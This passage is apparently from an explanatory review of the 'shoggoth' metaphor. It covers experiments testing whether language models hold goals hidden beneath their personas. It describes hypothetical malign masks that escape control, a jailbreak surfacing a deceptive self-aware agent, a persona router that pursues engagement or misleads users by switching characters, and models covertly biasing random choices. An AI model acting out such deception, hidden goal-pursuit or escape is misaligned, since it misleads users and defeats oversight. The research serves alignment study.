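Another objection was that Robert_AIZI had misunderstood shoggoths. A commenter said that people chose this monster because it is incomprehensible and doesn't have motives in the way humans do, so a shoggoth might turn out to be a pile of masks. Others had always thought of the shoggoth as a pile of masks, with the smiling one having become the default.

Robert_AIZI replied that he agreed if "shoggoth" just means a pile of masks that different contexts activate, but he doubted that most people hear the word that way. He admitted that he hadn't read Lovecraft, but thought that a metaphor communicates badly once enough people misunderstand it. The commenter insisted that the model does have a true nature, which is whatever process predicts the next token. Robert_AIZI accepted this in the sense that the laws of physics are the true nature of the universe,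 and objected only to inferring a God of physics from them.

The novella doesn't fully support either side. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* finds no motive for the shoggoths' revolt, but also quotes a line giving them a "separate and occasionally stubborn volition". In any case, people who use "shoggoth" to mean a process without wants don't disagree with Robert_AIZI about language models.

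### Whether friendly masks are enough

Commenters also disputed Robert_AIZI's view that humanity could coexist with a powerful model wearing friendly masks. One pointed out that a big enough pile of masks would include a malign superintelligence. Someone answered that this was still an easier problem, because a model with no true identity could change to a friendly mask.

Another suggestion was that a mask might protect itself. A mask controls the model's behaviour while it is on, and if it understood its situation, it would have reason to prevent the shoggoth from waking up or another agent from taking over. This is reassuring if the mask is friendly, but a malign mask would have the same reason to protect itself.

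The sceptics replied that nobody knows how to get a friendly mask. Current masks act friendly on most inputs, but that isn't enough to make them what LessWrong writers call "Friendly", meaning reliably good for humanity. A malign mask would need to escape, or send instructions to the wrong people, only once, and replacing it wouldn't guarantee that it never came back. If each conversation had an independent one-in-a-million chance of bringing it out, the chance of it appearing at least once in a million conversations would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

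If the model is a machine that makes characters, developers can't find and remove all the bad masks, because a new prompt may produce another. The commenter who described the model this way expected a catastrophe to begin with an input that makes the model simulate a deceptive, self-aware agent, which then steers the output until it escapes. Dearnaley similarly warned that even if a model's default assistants were 99.99% free of deceit, nobody could be sure what a future jailbreak would bring out.

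## Tests of whether one goal runs through every persona

Almost three years after Robert_AIZI's post, three researchers at Anthropic restated his question in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Much as Scott Alexander did, they hold that post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters a base model can play, the Assistant. If they are right, anyone who understands the Assistant's traits can predict most of what a chatbot does. They also ask whether this account is complete, and especially whether any agency exists outside the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to get the preferred result.

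### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Marks and colleagues arrange the possible answers on a spectrum. On the shoggoth view, at one end, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. They compare the model to an actor who makes Hamlet call for higher actors' salaries, except that the shoggoth's goals need not be human ones. Someone could then know everything about the Assistant and still be surprised by what the chatbot does. In a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, the model might even stop playing the Assistant.

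The operating-system view, at the other end, applies Janus's simulator theory to post-trained models. It holds that all the goals still belong to the simulated characters. A looser version allows small changes to the simulator, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they don't add up to a new agent.

The router view lies between the two. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to play. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep its users engaged. The mechanism could in effect search the personas for one that a given user finds engaging. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it.

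Deception could arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user without any character lying.

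Robert_AIZI's proposed test for a real self is to look for a common aim that distorts unrelated personas. This test would easily miss a router, a mechanism that chooses which persona the model adopts, because a router could leave every persona intact and pursue its goal only through that choice. A collection of personas could therefore have a goal that no single persona has. But Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with the personas, so its goal should be a fairly predictable product of its training. A router also couldn't act without a persona.

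Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. But a model that can already simulate goal-directed people can satisfy its post-training more easily by adapting one of those personas. Much more post-training could weaken this argument, but they had not noticed their account getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

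### A coin flip on the user's turn

One way to look for goals outside the Assistant is to take the model out of the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. It wrote the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook (a file format for code) instead of a poem, as if the request had been text in such a file. They say that post-trained models usually behave like base models in these conditions, and count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view. This is fairly weak evidence, because a hidden agent would have little to gain from interfering with a stray code file.

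There are exceptions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, it changes the subject every time, even though the Assistant isn't the one writing. A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain. A user's message says that a coin will decide which of two tasks the user wants done. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to predict the user's next word.

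Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, although nothing in the message favours either outcome. Marks and colleagues made 50 variants from five tasks the model likes and five it dislikes, swapping which task went with heads. The model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The underlying model may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, as a shoggoth might. It may have learned to predict stories in which things generally go the way the Assistant would like. Or the cause may be "persona leakage", where post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits so broadly that they affect what other speakers say. Leakage is compatible with the operating-system view, since the preference still belongs to the Assistant. All three explanations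 start from the Assistant's preferences, so the coin-flip result is not evidence of a goal that the mask lacks.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Nguyen subtracted the probability of the harmful outcome from that of the harmless one, so a fair coin scores zero. Base models scored close to zero. Among the post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, which means it gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08, or 54%. OLMo's developers publish versions of their models from each stage of training, which let Nguyen see when the bias appeared. It came mainly from training on pairs of chat replies, one ranked above the other. A related OLMo model, whose pairs were ranked by quality of reasoning instead, did not develop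 the bias.

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had made broadly malicious by fine-tuning them on narrow material such as risky financial advice. The users in the training data made ordinary requests, and the training changed only the assistant's replies. After training on the financial advice, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to −0.17, meaning it now predicted that the coin would pick the harmful task. The larger Qwen models were still biased towards the harmless task, but less than before.

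The bias therefore changes when the Assistant's character changes, as expected from leakage. But Nguyen points out that post-training might instead have put preferences into the predictor itself, leaving no neutral simulator underneath. To tell these explanations apart, Nguyen suggests training models to have several distinct characters and checking whether the bias follows each one.

The Assistant can also covertly bias a choice on its own turn, so concealed steering doesn't have to come from something behind the mask. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), models asked to choose an activity at random lean towards the ones they prefer. When they could use a clock reading for randomness, they often decided how to interpret the number only after seeing it. A coin-flip tool, for which heads has an obvious meaning, removed much of the bias.

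### Whether personas share preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside the network for something common to what different personas want. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to do. The pool of 6,000 tasks ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that task to others. They then recorded the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, at the end of each task's text. Finally, they fitted a linear probe,

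predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations and the fitting sets w and b. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same procedure gave 0.94 on a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

The direction w also affected Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention.

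They had fitted this probe to the Assistant alone, with no persona prompt. They then applied it to Gemma while it played six other personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Kross is the most informative case because his utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so he slightly tends to like what the Assistant dislikes. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's tastes should have scored near that baseline on Kross, but its predictions correlated with his utilities at 0.243. This correlation is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. A probe trained on any of the seven personas beat the same kind of baseline on all the others.

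The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery that marks a task as attractive, but differ in which tasks they find attractive. Steering open-ended replies along w supports this reading, because it could make Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrary. If w represented one goal common to all the personas, steering should have made them more alike.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a common identity underlies the personas. If one does, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another might make errors that resemble that identity's preferences. They took 30 such pairings among the six prompted personas, statistically removed the part of the predictions explained by the two personas' own preferences, and compared the remainder with the preferences of the other personas. The remainder matched the mathematician's preferences most closely. The Assistant came second,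 about level with Aura and the strategist, so they found no clear attractor independent of the persona.

The experiment tested whether the Assistant lies beneath the other personas, which is nearly the reverse of the shoggoth picture, where the Assistant is the mask. Comparing the seven personas wouldn't reveal an alien goal that resembled none of them, and such a goal might not affect a choice between a maths problem and a short story at all.

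The evidence for sharing is also limited because most of the personas were only prompts given to one post-trained model. The probe transferred to eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the transfer almost vanished. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the Assistant. Steering also failed to control the Qwen model's choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to represent several personas' preferences in a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate. If so, larger models could be closer to the separate masks that the word "pile" suggests.

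### Forty stories and the same caution

A choice between two tasks leaves little room to pursue a long-term aim. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had models play characters through whole stories. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each roughly 50 to 70% of the way through, and let the characters continue from there. A card described each character's personality, relationships, private knowledge and goals, and no program directed the plot. Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played all 40 stories.

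The replays drifted away from the original endings in the same direction. The central conflict is resolved in 39 of the 40 originals, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided anything irreversible, and waited. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

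When Zhang and colleagues interviewed the characters during the stories, their answers were still largely consistent with their character cards, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100.

To find out what the model itself contributed, the researchers revisited 3,846 consequential choices that characters had made. They replaced each character's card with only a name, location and factual memories, left the story so far unchanged, and had the model choose again. Another model graded both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross, which covers force, threats, theft and deception. It also judged which steps the original card called for, without seeing what the character had done.

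The main analysis used the 2,824 choices made by characters who had passed the interviews. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model without the card did something the card would have allowed. It was too cautious for the character in about one in six and too forceful in about one in ten, so it leaned somewhat towards caution. This tendency was strongest when the card called for crossing a line. Even with the card, characters then stopped short 20% of the time, compared with 3% when the card called only for pressing. One of them, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint and affirmed this in every interview. She backed down at a point where her card called for force, and the model without her card did the same.

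These comparisons are imperfect. The story before each choice was written with the card in place, so some of the card's influence remained after the card was removed. Language models also ran the world around the characters and may have added caution. Each story had only one original ending, so some of the drift may be what any new storyteller would introduce. Still, when GPT-5.5 replayed all the stories without any cards, its plots were even quieter and left more of the tension unresolved, so the cards probably did not cause the drift.

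The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer than the others to what Robert_AIZI asked for, since it found a common tendency in unrelated roles, but that is not enough to show a hidden goal. An agent with a goal changes its methods to suit the circumstances. If a model had a hidden goal of making paperclips, its characters should be cautious where caution leads to more paperclips and reckless where recklessness does. In *ANIMASK*, the characters held back whether the story was about a drought or a family, and the replays have no obvious common result beyond conflicts left open. To show that the caution serves a goal, researchers would need to identify the outcome it is meant to achieve. They could then write a story in which only boldness achieves that outcome and see whether the characters become bold. Nobody looked inside these models for a mechanistic goal either, so the caution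 is at most a behavioural goal.

The Assistant's own traits could produce the same pattern. Post-training teaches it to be harmless, and some of that restraint may carry over when it plays a villain. Zhang and colleagues note that removing a card reveals the post-trained assistant's default behaviour, not the base model's. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests how the traits might carry over. It reports that role-played personas keep, to varying degrees, a core of internal features associated with the Assistant, and add their own content across the network's layers. Running the same stories on base models would help to test this, if the models could stay in character for long enough. If the caution disappeared, post-training would be the likely source.

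### The Assistant's place among the personas

If the Assistant's traits carry over into other roles, it is more than one mask among many. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with 275 roles played by three open models. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. A base version of one model had nearly the same direction, so the scale existed before post-training created the Assistant.

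The Assistant also serves as a baseline for other personas. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B play various characters and asked each one whether it had written a given summary. For distinctive characters such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of the answer was how much less surprising the text was to the character than to the Assistant. None of the 22 other personas G. tried in the Assistant's place worked as well across these characters. This is only a correlation, and it concerns how characters recognise text rather than what they want.

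Some models also return to the Assistant persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents that had lost the system prompt containing their assigned persona. Some kept working in an apparently normal way but identified themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. Rich conversation could keep the assigned persona going for a time. The Assistant is what *Where is the Mind?* calls a "privileged persona" in the sense that some models return to it, though these agents had only switched from one persona to another.

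Post-training holds models to this default only loosely. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI. The researchers also deliberately pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant. If there was a single hidden character, this might have brought it out. Instead, Qwen tended to invent human life stories, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman identities. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose, which is another mask by Robert_AIZI's reasoning.
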